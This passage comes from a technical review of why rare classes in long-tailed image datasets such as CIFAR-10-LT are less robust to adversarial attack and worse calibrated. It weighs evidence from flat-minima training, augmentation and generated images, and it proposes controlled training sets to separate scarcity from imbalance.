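| 10 | Adversarial training | 68.9 | 24.5 | 78 |
| 10 | AWP | 70.8 | 26.1 | 80 |
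| 100 | Adversarial training | 40.5 | 10.9 | 82 |
| 100 | AWP | 40.9 | 11.7 | 84 |

AWP helped the two largest classes about as much as the eight smallest. Flatter minima may reduce vulnerability in general, but these results are no evidence that sharpness makes rare classes weaker. AWP does not optimise flatness separately for each class, so a class-specific method might give a different result. Yue and colleagues mention one such method, class-conditional sharpness-aware minimisation, among those aimed at clean accuracy.

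The main evidence for calibration is the experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which training for flat minima lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10-LT. They did not measure robust accuracy, which was measured in the AWP experiments without calibration. The two sets of results show that a preference for flat minima can accompany improvement in either problem, but not that the same network improves on both.

The usual measure of sharpness also has a weakness as an explanation, because it can change when the network's outputs do not. In a network with ReLU units, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged, so confidence and input margins stay the same. But a weight change of a given size has a different effect, so the measured sharpness changes. Confidence can distort the measurement too. For two classes, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the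 logit margin is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. This curvature is 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so an overconfident network can look flat on its training images because it is so confident about them.

### More varied training images

If a shortage of examples is the problem, a network should benefit from more varied images of its rare classes. Yue and colleagues' RandAugment experiment supports this, since each type of image change they added to the original eleven raised robustness further.

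Augmentation should also help more when images are scarcer. Adding RandAugment to balanced softmax raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points at an imbalance ratio of 10, 1.0 at 20, 2.5 at 50 and 2.0 at 100. This loosely fits the prediction, but repeated runs varied by about half a point. The results also don't isolate the effect of scarcity, because augmentation makes the images of head classes more varied too, and a higher imbalance ratio changes the class proportions as well as the number of images.

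Generated images had a larger effect. Yue and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on CIFAR-10-LT, a long-tailed set of about 14,000 images with only 100 in the smallest class. They then generated 100,000 images per class. Adding these to the classifier's training data raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 39.5% and natural accuracy from 68.9% to 72.6%, without new photographs of rare classes. Because the generated set was both large and balanced, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more images and how much from equal class proportions.

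Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for RobustLT. They compare its larger perturbations for rare classes to augmentation and show plots in which the attacked images from those classes are more spread out. The plots are weak evidence that greater variety caused the gain in robustness, because larger perturbations would probably spread images out anyway. The plots were also made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and does not reliably preserve distances.

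None of these experiments reports calibration error. More varied images could reduce overconfidence by making each one harder to memorise, but they could also raise accuracy and confidence equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

### Separating scarcity from imbalance

In the usual long-tailed datasets, a higher imbalance ratio makes the rare classes both smaller and less frequent. Two further training sets would help to separate the effects:

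| Training set | Images in largest class | Images in smallest class | Difference in class offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 4.6 |
| The same with half of every class | 2,500 | 25 | 4.6 |
| Balanced, 50 images per class | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Halving the number of images in every class keeps the proportions and therefore the offset. If rare classes then became more overconfident and the attack overturned more of their correct answers, scarcity would be responsible. The small balanced set keeps 50 images in the smallest class and removes the imbalance. Comparisons with this set are harder to interpret because the network also loses thousands of head images from which it could learn features that all classes share.

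Wu and colleagues shrank a balanced training set and showed that scarcity can do damage without any imbalance, although for cats relative frequency mattered more than the number of images. They did not measure calibration.

A replication with long-tailed class proportions would need to measure confidence and input margins in the same networks. If memorisation explains both problems, both should shrink as every class grows by the same factor, especially in the tail. The class offset between the largest and smallest classes would stay at 4.6 throughout, so an error caused only by the offset would persist wherever images are truly ambiguous.
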